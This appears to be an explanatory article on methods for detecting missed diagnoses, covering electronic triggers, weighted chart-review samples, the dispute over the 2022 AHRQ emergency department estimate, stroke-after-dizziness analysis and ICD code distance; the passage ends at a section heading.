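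Researchers applied six triggers to the VA's national records, which cover 1,321 sites. They searched only treat-and-release visits, in which the patient goes home from the emergency department. One broad trigger flagged unexpected returns to an emergency department, and another flagged unexpected hospital stays. A third looked for a symptom followed by a stroke, much like the dizziness rule in the invented example. A fourth looked for other pairs of symptom and disease. AHRQ PSNet's *Implementation of electronic triggers to identify diagnostic errors in emergency departments* (2024) gives the example of a visit for chest pain followed by a heart attack within seven days.

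The abdominal pain rule required abdominal pain, an abnormal temperature and a hospital stay soon afterwards (Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues, *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, 2024). The last rule flagged abnormal test results that nobody had followed up. Practical Reviews' *Assessing Performance of E-Triggers to Identify Diagnostic Errors in the ED* lists the tests as blood cultures, urine cultures and thyroid-stimulating hormone tests, which check the thyroid gland.

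Physicians then read at least 100 randomly chosen charts for each trigger, 625 in all. The last column of the table is the number of flagged records multiplied by the positive predictive value, which estimates how many missed opportunities the reviewers would have found by reading every flagged chart.

| Trigger | Visits searched | Records flagged | Missed opportunities in charts read | Positive predictive value | Estimated total in flagged records |
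|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfollowed test result | 1.85 million | 2,090 | 55 | 52.4% | 1,100 |
| Stroke | 8.79 million | 203 | 47 | 47.0% | 95 |
| Abdominal pain | 1.85 million | 170 | 31 | 25.8% | 44 |
| Unexpected hospital stay | 1.85 million | 14,879 | 23 | 23.0% | 3,400 |
| Other symptom-disease pairs | 3.69 million | 1,981 | 18 | 18.0% | 360 |
| Unexpected emergency return | 1.85 million | 116,785 | 11 | 11.0% | 12,800 |

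The trigger with the lowest predictive value probably flagged the most errors by far. The estimate of 12,800 errors is rough because it rests on 11 charts, and with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 6,000 to 20,000. Even the low end is several times the combined total for the stroke, abdominal pain, symptom-disease and test-result rules. But reading all 116,785 charts at 15 minutes each would take one person about 14 years of full-time work.

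The stroke rule has the opposite problem. Its reviewers found an error in almost half the charts, but it flagged only 203 visits in five years, or about 40 a year across the country. A single emergency department would have very few cases to learn from, and could not tell from them whether its diagnosis of stroke was getting better or worse.

The test-result rule had the highest predictive value, probably because reviewers can easily see whether anyone acted on a result, as with the follow-up triggers in primary care. It also catches a different kind of failure from the other rules, because a blood culture takes a day or more to grow. The result often arrives after the patient has left, and the emergency doctor may have done nothing wrong during the visit. The researchers excluded these cases when they studied what went wrong during visits. In 108 of the remaining 130 missed opportunities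 (83.1 percent), the breakdown involved the encounter between patient and clinician, such as an incomplete physical examination or a failure to read earlier notes.

Of the 185 missed opportunities, 20 led to severe harm and 54 to moderate harm. The reviewers agreed on 72 to 100 percent of charts, depending on the trigger. Unlike kappas, these percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Where 11 percent of charts contain an error, two people who each randomly marked 11 percent of charts as errors would agree about 80 percent of the time.

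### Three triggers in five children's emergency departments

*Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* covered five paediatric emergency departments that together receive about 388,000 visits a year. Its first trigger selected children who made an unscheduled return within 10 days and were admitted to hospital. The second selected children who moved from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of admission, and the third selected those who died within 24 hours of the emergency visit.

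The first trigger flagged 7,615 records in 2019, too many to read, so the team took a random sample of about 400 from each department. The flagged records from the other two triggers brought the total to 2,937. An emergency physician at the same hospital skimmed each chart and dismissed it if an error seemed very unlikely. In a typical dismissed case, a child had gone home with a cold that later turned into bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. Physicians also dismissed unrelated return visits, visits for mental health complaints, cases where the child was dead or undergoing resuscitation on arrival, and records the query had picked up by mistake.

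This first screen removed 2,786 charts, or 95 percent. The physicians read the other 151 in detail and scored them with the Revised Safer Dx Instrument. The form has 13 items, each rated from 1 to 7. The last item is an overall rating, and a score of 5 or more on it counts as a missed opportunity. Only six charts scored 4 on that item, and these went to the second reviewer at the same hospital.

The reviewers found missed opportunities in 76 charts, half of those they read in detail. The triggers had flagged 2,937 records, so their positive predictive value was 2.6 percent. The 50 percent figure describes the triggers combined with a doctor's quick judgement. The positive predictive value was 3.0 percent (60 of 1,996) for the return trigger alone and 1.9 percent (16 of 829) for the move to intensive care. None of the 112 deaths involved a missed opportunity, although many hospitals use death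 soon after an emergency visit as a quality measure.

Brain lesions, infections and bleeds were the most common missed diagnoses, with 14 cases, followed by pneumonia or lung abscess with 12 and appendicitis with 8. In 23 of the 76 cases, the emergency doctor had written the correct diagnosis in a list of possibilities at the first visit. In 34 it was not on the list, and in 19 the notes had no list. Reviewers judged that 41 of the children had been harmed, and that the hospital's own quality assurance process had uncovered only one of the 76 errors.

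### Why similar rules gave such different yields

The VA's hospital-stay trigger and the first paediatric trigger both select patients who went home from an emergency department and were soon admitted to hospital. Reviewers found errors in 23 percent of the VA charts but only 3 percent of the paediatric charts.

The quick first screen could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. A doctor who spends a minute or two on a chart may overlook an error, and nobody checked a sample of the dismissed charts. However, reviewers dismissed about 1,893 of the 1,996 return-visit charts. To bring the yield up to 23 percent, about 400 of those, or more than one in five, would have to contain an error that the first reader missed. That is hard to believe, because the first readers were trained emergency physicians who set a chart aside when they judged an error "very unlikely."

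The patients probably matter more, since the results for children are similar across studies, as are the results for adults. The VA patients whose charts reviewers read had an average age of 62.5, and 88.5 percent were men. Young children get many infections that worsen for a day or two after a reasonable decision to send them home. The paediatric study cites two earlier studies of children who returned and were admitted to hospital. Those studies found errors in 3.8 and 4.8 percent of cases, even though they used different reviewers and procedures. The closest comparison in adults is the trigger that flags hospital admission after a primary care visit, which had a yield of 20.9 percent.

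Small differences between triggers can also affect how many errors they find. An earlier study of adults who returned to an emergency department and then went into intensive care found errors in 13.7 percent, and the paediatric team compared this with the 1.9 percent yield of its own intensive-care trigger. But the paediatric trigger doesn't require a return visit. It flags children whom the emergency doctor had already recognised as ill and admitted. Many then got worse in ways that a different diagnosis could not have prevented.

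The reviewers' judgment is the hardest factor to measure. In the paediatric study, doctors judged care given in their own department. All five departments used the same query and form, but the share of flagged charts with an error ranged from 0.6 percent to 4.4 percent. The department with the lowest share may have made fewer errors, or its reviewers may have been slower to call something an error. The team acknowledged that even experienced reviewers can be reluctant to do so. The results can't show which explanation is right, because no reviewer read charts from more than one department.

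In *Identifying diagnostic errors in the emergency department using trigger-based strategies*, Mahajan, Bellolio and colleagues concluded that previously proposed triggers find some diagnostic errors in this setting too, but not all of them. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was the most common diagnosis among the cases with errors, accounting for 11 cases (34.4 percent). Patients with vague complaints, such as confusion or shortness of breath, were at higher risk of an error. A rule that pairs one symptom with one disease suits these patients poorly, because the same complaint can lead to many different diagnoses. *Incorporating Machine Learning Driven Factors in the Design of Electronic-triggers to Detect* (2025) started from the same 10-day return rule and tested whether machine learning could improve on it.

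### Errors among patients already in hospital

Researchers can't rely on return visits to find missed diagnoses among patients on a hospital ward, so they usually look for serious deterioration instead. A team working with 29 US academic medical centres randomly sampled adults who were admitted with general medical conditions in 2019 and then died, moved to intensive care, or both. Two trained clinicians read each of the 2,428 records.

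The reviewers found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 550 patients. The published rate is 23.0 percent (95 percent interval, 20.9 to 25.3), which presumably includes an adjustment for how the team drew the sample, since the raw fraction is 22.7 percent. The reviewers judged that an error had contributed to temporary harm, permanent harm or death in 17.8 percent of patients. Among the 1,863 patients who died, they judged that an error had contributed to 121 of the deaths, or 6.6 percent.

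The team also estimated that hospitals could avoid 21.4 percent of errors by eliminating problems in assessing the patient, and 19.9 percent by eliminating problems in ordering and interpreting tests. Both estimates assume that these problems caused the errors associated with them, which is difficult to establish when the same reviewers identify both the problems and the errors.

The sample included nobody who recovered on an ordinary ward and went home, as the great majority of patients do. Its 23 percent rate of diagnostic error therefore can't be used to estimate how many hospital patients overall are misdiagnosed.

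Dalal, Plombon and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, aimed to include them. They studied general medicine patients at one large academic hospital in Boston between July 2019 and September 2021, leaving out April to December 2020 because the pandemic disrupted the wards and the records. After excluding stays shorter than 24 hours or longer than 21 days, they had 9,147 cases.

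To make better use of the reviewers' time, Dalal and colleagues divided the 9,147 patients into four groups and sampled each at a different rate. A simple random sample of 675 would have included only about ten of the 130 patients who moved to intensive care after the first day. The researchers took all the intensive-care transfers, 38.5 percent of the other patients who died within 90 days of admission, 7 percent of patients with "complex clinical events", and 2.4 percent of the rest. The complex events included a new need for oxygen, a kidney injury, an emergency team call, and notes that disagreed about the diagnosis.

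### Weighting the sample back to the whole hospital

The reviewers found harmful errors in 84 of the 675 cases, or 12.4 percent. This is too high for the hospital as a whole, because intensive-care transfers made up 19 percent of the sample but only 1.4 percent of the patients. To correct for this, Dalal and colleagues weighted each case by one divided by its chance of selection. Every intensive-care transfer was in the sample, so each counts once. A patient in the lowest-risk group had a 2.4 percent chance of selection, so each one sampled counts as about 42 patients (1/0.024).

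| Group | Share sampled | Cases read | Harmful errors found | Rate in group | Patients each case stands for | Estimated harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to intensive care | 100% | 130 | 37 | 28.5% | 1 | 37 |
| Died within 90 days | 38.5% | 141 | 18 | 12.8% | 2.6 | 47 |
| Complex clinical events | 7% | 298 | 23 | 7.7% | 14.3 | 329 |
| None of these | 2.4% | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | 41.7 | 250 |
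| All | | 675 | 84 | | | about 660 |

The weighted estimate is then

(37/1 + 18/0.385 + 23/0.07 + 6/0.024) / 9,147 ≈ 662 / 9,147 ≈ 7.2 percent

or about one patient in 14. The same calculation works for any sample in which the researchers know each case's chance of selection. It cannot repair a sample in which some patients had no chance at all, since no weight turns zero cases into an estimate. This is why nobody can weight the 29-hospital sample to produce a rate for all inpatients.

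The 23 percent figure includes every diagnostic error, while the 7.2 percent figure includes only harmful ones, and the two studies also cover different groups of patients. The results are close for patients transferred to intensive care, who appear in both samples. Dalal and colleagues found harmful errors in 28.5 percent of these transfers, and they report a corresponding figure of 26 percent for the 29-hospital study. The Boston hospital therefore doesn't seem to have been much better or worse than the others at diagnosing its sickest patients.

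In the weighted figures, patients who died or went to intensive care account for about 84 of the 660 harmful errors, or one in eight. A search restricted to those patients would miss most harmful errors, though not the most severe. Of the 84 errors reviewers actually found, 43 led to major or fatal harm, and none of these occurred in the lowest-risk group. The weighted rate of severe harm was 1.1 percent.

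This distinction may explain why earlier estimates were low. A systematic review cited by Dalal and colleagues, based mostly on patients with severe outcomes, estimated that 0.7 percent of inpatients experienced a harmful diagnostic error. In another study they cite, reviewers using a general-purpose trigger tool at 11 hospitals attributed only 10 of nearly 1,000 harmful events to a diagnostic error. The Boston figure for severe harm is close to the older estimate. Most of the increase comes from milder harm, which reviewers are likely to find only by studying how clinicians reached the diagnosis.

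In one Boston case, doctors were late to discover that a pelvic abscess was the source of a patient's bloodstream infection. The patient did not die or go to intensive care. In another case, doctors missed fluid around the lungs, which was found during a later hospital stay. That patient died after leaving hospital, which put the case in a high-risk group, but the missed fluid did not cause the death, so reviewers could learn nothing about the error from it.

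Like the national outpatient estimate, the 7.2 percent estimate depends heavily on a few charts. The six errors that reviewers found in the lowest-risk group stand for about 250 errors in the estimate. The overall rate would have been 5.9 percent if they had found three errors in that group, and 8.6 percent if they had found nine. The published 95 percent interval, 4.66 to 9.80 percent, allows for this chance variation.

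It does not allow for mistakes in judgement. Two reviewers read each case independently, with moderate agreement (kappa 0.52). They then discussed the case, and an expert panel examined the doubtful ones. Agreement between the discussed verdicts and the panel's was much higher (0.87), but the panel could see the reviewers' forms, so this figure doesn't show whether independent readers would reach the same answer. The study also did not cover the hospital's cancer and heart services, which could explain why the reviewers saw few missed cancers or vascular diseases.

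### The dispute over the 2022 federal review

No one had a comparable sample for US emergency departments when AHRQ published a national estimate in December 2022. The estimate came from *Diagnostic errors in the emergency department*, a review by Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues (2022) at Johns Hopkins University. From 19,127 citations, they selected 279 studies of how often emergency doctors make diagnostic errors and how much harm results.

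*Diagnostic errors in the emergency department* estimates that emergency doctors misdiagnose 5.7 percent of patients, that 2.0 percent suffer harm as a result and that about 0.3 percent suffer serious harm. At 130 million emergency visits a year, these rates give 7.4 million errors, 2.6 million harmed patients and 371,000 serious harms. The paper's "plausible ranges" are 5.1 to 10.2 million for the errors and 142,000 to 909,000 for the serious harms. News reports mostly led with the central figures.

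The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) objected at once. Its *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022) called the review's conclusions "misleading, incomplete, and erroneous". It also criticized the review for relying on data from Spain and Switzerland, where doctors had no residency training in emergency medicine at the time of the research. The review included many studies, but according to *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, critics pointed out that its most important estimates came from only three primary studies.

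The review's estimate of deaths, 0.2 percent of visits or about 250,000 a year, drew the most criticism. Freeman's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* traces the rate to a study of 503 patients sent home from two Canadian emergency departments in the late 2000s. One of the 503, or 0.2 percent, died unexpectedly after a delayed diagnosis. With only one death, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.005 to 1.1 percent, or from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023) recounts that the review called this interval "implausibly wide" and substituted its own range of 0.1 to 0.4 percent.

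Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who study diagnostic errors. One of the technical experts who commented on the draft wanted every national extrapolation removed. Hardeep Singh complained in the public comments of "'convenient' extrapolations and cherry picking", and later objected that some of the underlying studies had not measured diagnostic error at all. Singh's own estimate of 12 million outpatient errors also extrapolates from a few charts to the whole country. But his reviewers read American charts to find errors, so there is less doubt about what his figure measures, even though its sampling error is wide.

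Other objections are weaker. Jeremiah Schuur, a patient safety expert, told ACEP Now that if the review were right, emergency physicians would miss a diagnosis every shift. He said this didn't match his experience of hospital meetings about cases that had gone wrong. But those meetings only cover errors that somebody has noticed, and in the paediatric study quality assurance had found just one in 76.

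An emergency physician quoted by Freeman made the better point that an emergency department's main job is to rule out life-threatening disease rather than to find the exact diagnosis. A doctor who excludes the dangerous causes and sends someone home with "abdominal pain, cause unknown" may have done the job well, even if a specialist later diagnoses the cause. Whether such a case counts toward the 5.7 percent depends on the definition of error.

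The review team replied in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Freeman, that critics had misrepresented its estimate of deaths. The team wrote that it had checked the 0.2 percent death rate against several sources before applying it to the whole country. Two independent studies supported a rate of 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The rate also implied that diagnostic error caused 6.7 percent of deaths associated with emergency visits, which is within the 5.2 to 13 percent found in autopsy studies.

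The check against autopsy studies supports this weak estimate less than it appears to, because those studies overrepresent doubtful diagnoses. The percentages are also hard to reconcile. For 0.2 percent of visits to equal 6.7 percent of deaths, about 3 percent of visits must be followed by a death. At 130 million visits, that is 3.9 million deaths a year, more than the number of Americans who have died from all causes in any year. The percentages could still be correct for visits, since one person can make several before dying, but then the 250,000 would count some of the dead more than once.

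Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) replied on the review team's behalf to emergency physicians who felt attacked, saying that the rates were very similar to those in primary care and hospital wards. They quoted the review's description of the 5.7 percent as "a testament to the skill and capability of practicing emergency physicians". They accepted that the literature was imperfect and that some of the criticism was fair. Mark Graber, who had reviewed the draft, defended the team for being open about which studies it used and how it reached its number, and said that few good studies existed. AHRQ issued errata and an addendum in August 2023.

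The critics have the stronger argument about deaths, since one death among 503 patients cannot support a national total. The 5.7 percent estimate is harder to dismiss, although its precision is doubtful. The VA triggers do little to test it. Applying the four rules to 2019 visits gives about 17,400 missed opportunities in 1.85 million visits, or 0.9 percent, if few visits were flagged twice. That estimate excludes errors in unflagged charts, so the true rate could be several times higher.

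Springston notes in *Several Groups ‘Deeply Concerned’ About AHRQ’s ED Diagnostics Report* that the review itself called for studies to confirm its rates in US emergency departments. A weighted sample like the one in Boston would be a good start if it included patients whom no trigger had flagged. The researchers would probably have to phone many of these patients, because the chart of someone who went home and never came back often ends with the first diagnosis.

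## Comparing earlier and later diagnosis codes

Reading charts takes the most work in every search described so far. Two newer methods reduce that work by relying more on diagnosis codes. One counts how many patients with a harmless-sounding diagnosis soon return with a dangerous disease, and subtracts the number expected by coincidence. The other measures how far apart a patient's earlier and later codes are in the International Classification of Diseases.

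### Looking back from strokes, forward from dizziness

Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018) set out the first method in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*. It requires a symptom that doctors can mistake for something benign, such as dizziness, and a disease that gets worse quickly, such as stroke. After a small stroke, or a brief blockage that clears by itself, the risk of a major stroke is high for about a month and tapers off by 90 days. Diabetes and high blood pressure cause damage too steadily for a missed diagnosis to leave a visible pattern.

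An analyst can look back from the later diagnosis by taking everyone admitted with a stroke and checking what diagnoses they received at emergency visits in the preceding weeks. Among about 190,000 stroke admissions, earlier visits for "benign" dizziness were more common than expected and clustered in the days just before the stroke, while visits for abdominal or back pain showed no such pattern. An analyst can also look forward from the earlier diagnosis by taking everyone sent home with dizziness and counting their later strokes, which gives a rate per visit.

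Newman-Toker and colleagues examined linked records from nine US states in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (2014). They found that 2,243 stroke patients (1.2 percent) had gone home from an emergency department in the previous 30 days with a diagnosis of benign headache or dizziness, and called these probable misses. Another 23,809 (12.7 percent) had gone home with some other diagnosis unrelated to stroke. The team called these "potential" misses because some of the patients may have come in for an unrelated problem, such as a sprained ankle.

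### Subtracting the strokes that would have happened anyway

Some people with a harmless ear disorder have a stroke the following week by coincidence. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dizzy Stroke ED Specs*, the specification for a hospital quality measure based on this method, estimates the number of coincidences from the same patients' later strokes:

excess strokes = strokes on days 1–30 − (strokes on days 91–360) / 9

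The later window lasts 270 days, so dividing its stroke count by nine gives the average per 30 days. By day 91 the danger from a missed small stroke should have passed, and the remaining strokes represent the patients' ordinary risk. Both rates are per 10,000 visits. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to handle zero counts and excludes patients who had a stroke in the first 90 days from the later rate. An emergency department with many elderly patients will have more strokes in both windows, so subtracting the later rate from the earlier one removes much of the effect of age.

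For example, in *Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge*, Kerber, Sangha and colleagues (2026) followed 77,315 adults sent home from 13 Kaiser Permanente medical centres in southern California after an emergency visit for dizziness. Within 30 days, 94 of them were hospitalised with a stroke, or about 12 per 10,000.

| Time since the visit | New stroke admissions | Admissions per day |
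|---|---|---|
| First 2 days | 26 | 13.0 |
| Days 3–7 | 32 | 6.4 |
| Days 8–14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Days 15–30 | 26 | 1.6 |

The daily number of strokes was high in the first week, then fell by four-fifths and stayed level. If all 94 strokes had been coincidences, they would have occurred at a steady rate of about three a day. There is no reason for a person's ordinary risk of stroke to fall so sharply a week after a hospital visit, so most of the first-week strokes were probably in patients whose dizziness was an early sign of the stroke.

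Kerber and colleagues stopped counting strokes at 30 days, before the Johns Hopkins comparison window begins, but days 15 to 30 can serve as a rough substitute. There were 26 strokes in those 16 days, a rate equivalent to about 49 in 30 days. The excess is therefore 94 − 49 = 45 strokes, or 5.8 per 10,000 visits. The true excess may be somewhat larger, because the risk after a small stroke has not fully subsided by day 15.

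A burst could also appear if people who have just visited an emergency department were unwell and prone to every kind of emergency. To test this, Johns Hopkins Medicine plotted both strokes and heart attacks after 56,746 visits for benign dizziness. Strokes peaked in the first few weeks, while heart attacks stayed flat. Researchers found a similar contrast for sepsis. After 4,549 emergency visits for confusion or for fluid and salt imbalances, 26 patients went into hospital with sepsis within 30 days. That rate was 0.57 percent, compared with an expected 0.13 percent, an excess of 0.44 percentage points or about 20 patients. Visits for bruises and other superficial injuries were not followed by a burst of sepsis.

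These comparisons make general ill health an unlikely explanation, but they don't prove that every excess stroke was already detectable. Kerber and colleagues point out that high blood pressure or diabetes can cause dizziness now and a stroke later, in which case there was no stroke to miss at the visit. The subtraction removes this effect if the added risk is steady, but not if it is temporary. Strokes that cause dizziness usually affect the cerebellum or brainstem, at the back of the brain, and only 38 of the 94 patients (40 percent) had damage there, which is close to the 48 percent estimated by the subtraction.

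The calculation estimates the number of excess strokes but doesn't identify the patients. About 11 of the 58 strokes in the first week would be expected by coincidence, so a randomly chosen one has roughly a four-in-five chance of belonging to the excess. Even if it does, the missed diagnosis may have been a no-fault error. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* criticises the method because it measures average error and is hard to interpret for an individual. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes a more modest use for symptom-disease pairs, filtering out flagged charts where the earlier complaint had no plausible link to the later disease.

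### How large a problem 94 strokes represent

Kerber and colleagues conclude that harmful misses are rare. Only 33 of their patients, about one in 2,500, had a stroke that ended in death or discharge to a care facility or hospice, and some of those strokes were coincidences. They object to the 2022 federal review's estimate that doctors initially miss up to 40 percent of strokes that present with dizziness. They argue that counting only stroke patients leaves out the many dizzy patients who never have a stroke but would also undergo any new test.

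The two figures are compatible because doctors can miss a large share of the strokes among dizzy patients even when nearly everyone they send home is safe. Kerber's denominator is the right one for deciding whether to test everybody. Kerber and colleagues calculated that a test with 98 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would still produce about 25 false alarms for every true case.

But that ratio counts only disabling strokes as true cases. Liberman and Newman-Toker note that fewer than 20 percent of people with a small stroke or a temporary blockage have a major stroke within 90 days. If so, there are at least five missed small strokes for each one that leads to a later admission. The 45 excess strokes would then imply about 225 misses, and the same test would produce about 3.5 false alarms per true case. The fivefold multiplier is rough, but the false-alarm ratio depends heavily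 on whether a missed small stroke counts when the patient recovers.

### Checking the codes against charts

In a validation study published in 2021, researchers tested the dizziness-stroke pair against charts, using national VA records from 2016 and 2017. Their rule flagged 398 of 46,931 stroke-related admissions because the patient had gone home from an emergency department in the previous 30 days with a diagnosis of benign headache or dizziness. Trained reviewers read the charts for all 398.

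| Reviewers' verdict | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed opportunity | 124 | 31.2% |
| No missed opportunity | 93 | 23.4% |
| Wrongly coded | 162 | 40.7% |
| Inconclusive | 19 | 4.7% |

The reviewers agreed well (kappa 0.81), so the low positive predictive value is mainly due to wrong codes. Excluding the wrongly coded records, 53 percent of the remainder contained a missed opportunity. The stroke rule in the later study of six VA triggers reached 47 percent.

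Two in five flagged records had coding errors, although stroke codes are usually reliable. National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3614* cites research in which 90 percent of stroke codes were correct. A search for a rare combination of codes tends to pick up a higher share of errors. Few patients have a new stroke just after a visit for dizziness, but someone with an old stroke may visit often for dizziness and later enter hospital for another reason, where the old stroke is coded as new.

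Some coding errors cancel out in the observed-minus-expected calculation. If hospitals enter wrong stroke codes at a steady rate, the errors inflate the counts in both windows equally. But if a dizzy patient comes back after two days and a coder records a suspected stroke as a confirmed one, the error adds to the early burst and looks like a missed diagnosis.

Some of the 93 records with no missed opportunity may still be errors under the National Academies' definition, which is broader than the missed opportunities the reviewers were looking for. Liberman and Newman-Toker, who use that definition, also doubt that charts are a good test of their method, because doctors who miss a diagnosis often fail to record the findings that would reveal it. The VA results fit this concern, since documentation was inadequate in 66.9 percent of the missed cases and 28.0 percent of the others. Poor notes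 may reflect a poor examination, or reviewers may have assumed that an unrecorded examination did not take place.

Liberman and Newman-Toker would prefer to test whether the excess of strokes soon after the visit shrinks when a hospital improves its diagnosis of dizziness. That result would be persuasive, but Kerber and colleagues estimate that a study would need more than 200,000 visits to detect even a halving of disabling or fatal strokes.

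### Scoring hospitals

Johns Hopkins submitted its measure to the National Quality Forum (NQF), a US organisation that evaluates and endorses measures of health care quality. According to the NQF worksheet, the developers calculated scores for 967 emergency departments from Medicare records for 2015 to 2017, covering 383,017 patients. The mean excess was 17.7 strokes per 10,000 visits. This is about three times the rough Kaiser estimate, which is unsurprising because most Medicare patients are over 65.

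The scores for individual departments ranged from −29 to 165, and more than a quarter were negative. A negative score means patients had strokes less often in the first month than later. This mostly reflects chance, since sending people home can't prevent strokes. The average department had only about 396 patients in three years, so one stroke among them changes the score by about 25 points, which is more than the national mean.

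The NQF's methods panel had doubts about using the measure to compare hospitals. The median reliability was 0.59, below the panel's usual threshold of 0.7, on a scale where 0 means the differences between scores are entirely noise and 1 means they are entirely real. The test also covered only 967 of 5,503 facilities, because the developers excluded departments with fewer than 250 dizziness discharges in three years. Some panel members questioned the assumption that strokes after day 91 are unrelated to the original misdiagnosis. If a few are related, the measure subtracts too much and understates the harm.

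The panel nevertheless passed the measure with a moderate rating. The National Quality Forum (NQF)'s *Final Report Spring 2021* records that the measure was withdrawn in 2021 while still under review. The Vestibular Disorders Association's *Support outcome measures that reduce misdiagnosis of dizziness and stroke* reports that Johns Hopkins later submitted a version with a new number, and that the NQF's patient safety committee recommended endorsing it.

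Larger groups give more precise estimates. *Stroke hospitalization after misdiagnosis of “benign dizziness” is lower in specialty care* (Chang, Bery and colleagues, 2021) compared 117,117 patients diagnosed by general doctors with 27,238 diagnosed by neurologists or ear, nose and throat specialists. After matching patients on baseline stroke risk, it found 24.9 excess strokes per 10,000 visits in general care and 10.6 in specialty care. The 95 percent intervals, 18.6 to 31.2 and 6.3 to 14.9, do not overlap.

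Long-term stroke risk did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that the matching worked. But specialists may see more people who have been dizzy for months and fewer whose dizziness began that morning. People who have been dizzy for months are less likely to have a fresh stroke, so the gap could reflect differences between the patients as well as the doctors' skill.

### Strokes that the codes leave out

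Like triggers, these counts miss patients who go elsewhere. In Kerber and colleagues' study, 20 of the 94 strokes appeared only in bills from hospitals outside the network. These were often severe, and included 11 of the 33 strokes that ended in death or disability.

If the same share of strokes were missing from both windows, the excess would shrink by that share. But the loss may be greater among misdiagnosed patients. Liberman and Newman-Toker cite one study in which 25 percent of patients who returned to an emergency department chose a different health system, and another in which 37 percent of people with a missed brain haemorrhage went to a different hospital. They argue that a hospital can still follow its own trend, which is reasonable as long as the share of patients going elsewhere stays about the same.

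Comparing diagnosis codes can also miss deaths at home. Kerber and colleagues found four more deaths from stroke only by searching the national death index. In *Diagnostic spectrum of unplanned acute hospital admissions within 30 days*, a study of 6,460 older adults with vertigo, 12 people died within 30 days, four of them without a recorded hospital admission. In the same study, patients admitted after going home often had kidney, heart or lung problems or infections. A search that pairs dizziness only with stroke would count none of these conditions, even if a doctor had missed them.

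Coding habits at the first visit also affect how many missed strokes are counted. The Johns Hopkins measure includes only patients whose primary diagnosis was dizziness or an inner-ear disorder. In the Kaiser data, 37 of the 94 strokes followed visits where the patient had complained of dizziness but received a different primary diagnosis. One NQF committee member said that doctors often code such patients as having nausea. A department that did this more often would have fewer strokes counted against it without diagnosing patients any better, and Liberman and Newman-Toker acknowledge that hospitals could do it deliberately.

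Changes in coding can also create false trends. The mean Medicare score fell from 26.6 in 2009–2011 to 20.1 in 2012–2014 and 17.7 in 2015–2017. Diagnosis may have improved, but the number of departments included also changed, and the United States switched to a new edition of the diagnosis codes in October 2015.

### Measuring the distance between two codes

Symptom-disease analysis requires someone to choose the pair in advance, whereas code distance works for any two diagnoses. The International Classification of Diseases is arranged like a tree, with chapters that divide into groups of diseases, then single diseases, then subtypes. To measure the distance between two codes, a program counts the steps from one up to their nearest shared branch and down to the other. Two types of vertigo are close together, while vertigo and stroke are far apart because they belong to different chapters.

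*Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* tested this on 1,204 patients from a trial of diagnostic software in four Swiss emergency departments. The patients had abdominal pain, fever, fainting or vague complaints. Researchers recorded each patient's diagnosis on leaving the emergency department and the latest diagnosis within 14 days, and physicians coded both. Two emergency physicians judged whether each pair of diagnoses was truly discrepant, though they agreed only moderately when they rated the same cases. They classified 101 pairs as discrepant and 1,095 as not discrepant.

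The team tried four ways of calculating distance, and the simplest, counting steps, did as well as the others. The counts below follow from its published sensitivities and specificities.

| Minimum distance for a flag | Sensitivity | Specificity | Discrepancies missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 100% | 85% | 0 | 162 |
| 5 steps | 90% | 90% | about 10 | about 110 |
| 8 steps | 61% | 94% | about 39 | about 66 |
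| 9 steps | 14% | 99% | about 87 | about 11 |

With the two-step cutoff, a reviewer would have to read 263 cases instead of 1,204, and 38 percent of them would contain a discrepancy. Of the 162 false flags, 88 were cases where the later diagnosis was just more precise. Another 60 were complications that nobody could have foreseen, and 14 were the same diagnosis under different codes.

The area under the curve was 0.94 to 0.95. This is the probability that a randomly chosen discrepant pair is further apart than a randomly chosen pair without a discrepancy, counting ties as half. It sounds excellent, but most of the comparisons were easy. At the two-step cutoff, 933 of the 1,095 pairs without a discrepancy went unflagged, essentially because their codes had not changed. Every real discrepancy ranks above those pairs automatically. If A is the area among patients whose codes did change, then

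0.945 ≈ (933/1,095) × 1 + (162/1,095) × A

which gives an A of about 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. So the program is very good at noticing that a diagnosis has changed, which a simple check for different codes could do almost as well. The number of steps adds only a little information about whether the change matters.

The layout of the classification helps to explain why. The codes for benign positional vertigo (H81.1) and vertigo that originates in the brain (H81.4) are close together, although confusing the two conditions could be dangerous. A temporary blockage of blood to the brain (G45) is in the chapter on the nervous system, while a stroke (I63) is in the chapter on circulation. If a doctor correctly diagnosed the temporary blockage and warned of a stroke, the two codes would still be far apart.

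The perfect sensitivity at two steps also depends on records of later care, which were missing for 303 patients. The researchers assumed that these patients' diagnoses had not changed, so any wrong diagnosis among them counted as correct. Leaving these patients out would raise the share of discrepancy-free cases that the program falsely flagged from 15 percent to about 20 percent. The trial had also deliberately recruited patients who were hard to diagnose, and physicians assigned the codes for research. The team has not yet tested the method on billing codes, which may be less precise.

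Code distance has an advantage over a search for missed strokes because it works in both directions. If a doctor diagnoses a stroke and a neurologist later changes it to vertigo, the distance is the same as if vertigo had been changed to stroke. The symptom-disease method would not count this patient, because it counts only patients whose harmless diagnosis is followed by a dangerous disease.

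## How far chart reviewers can establish that a diagnosis was missed

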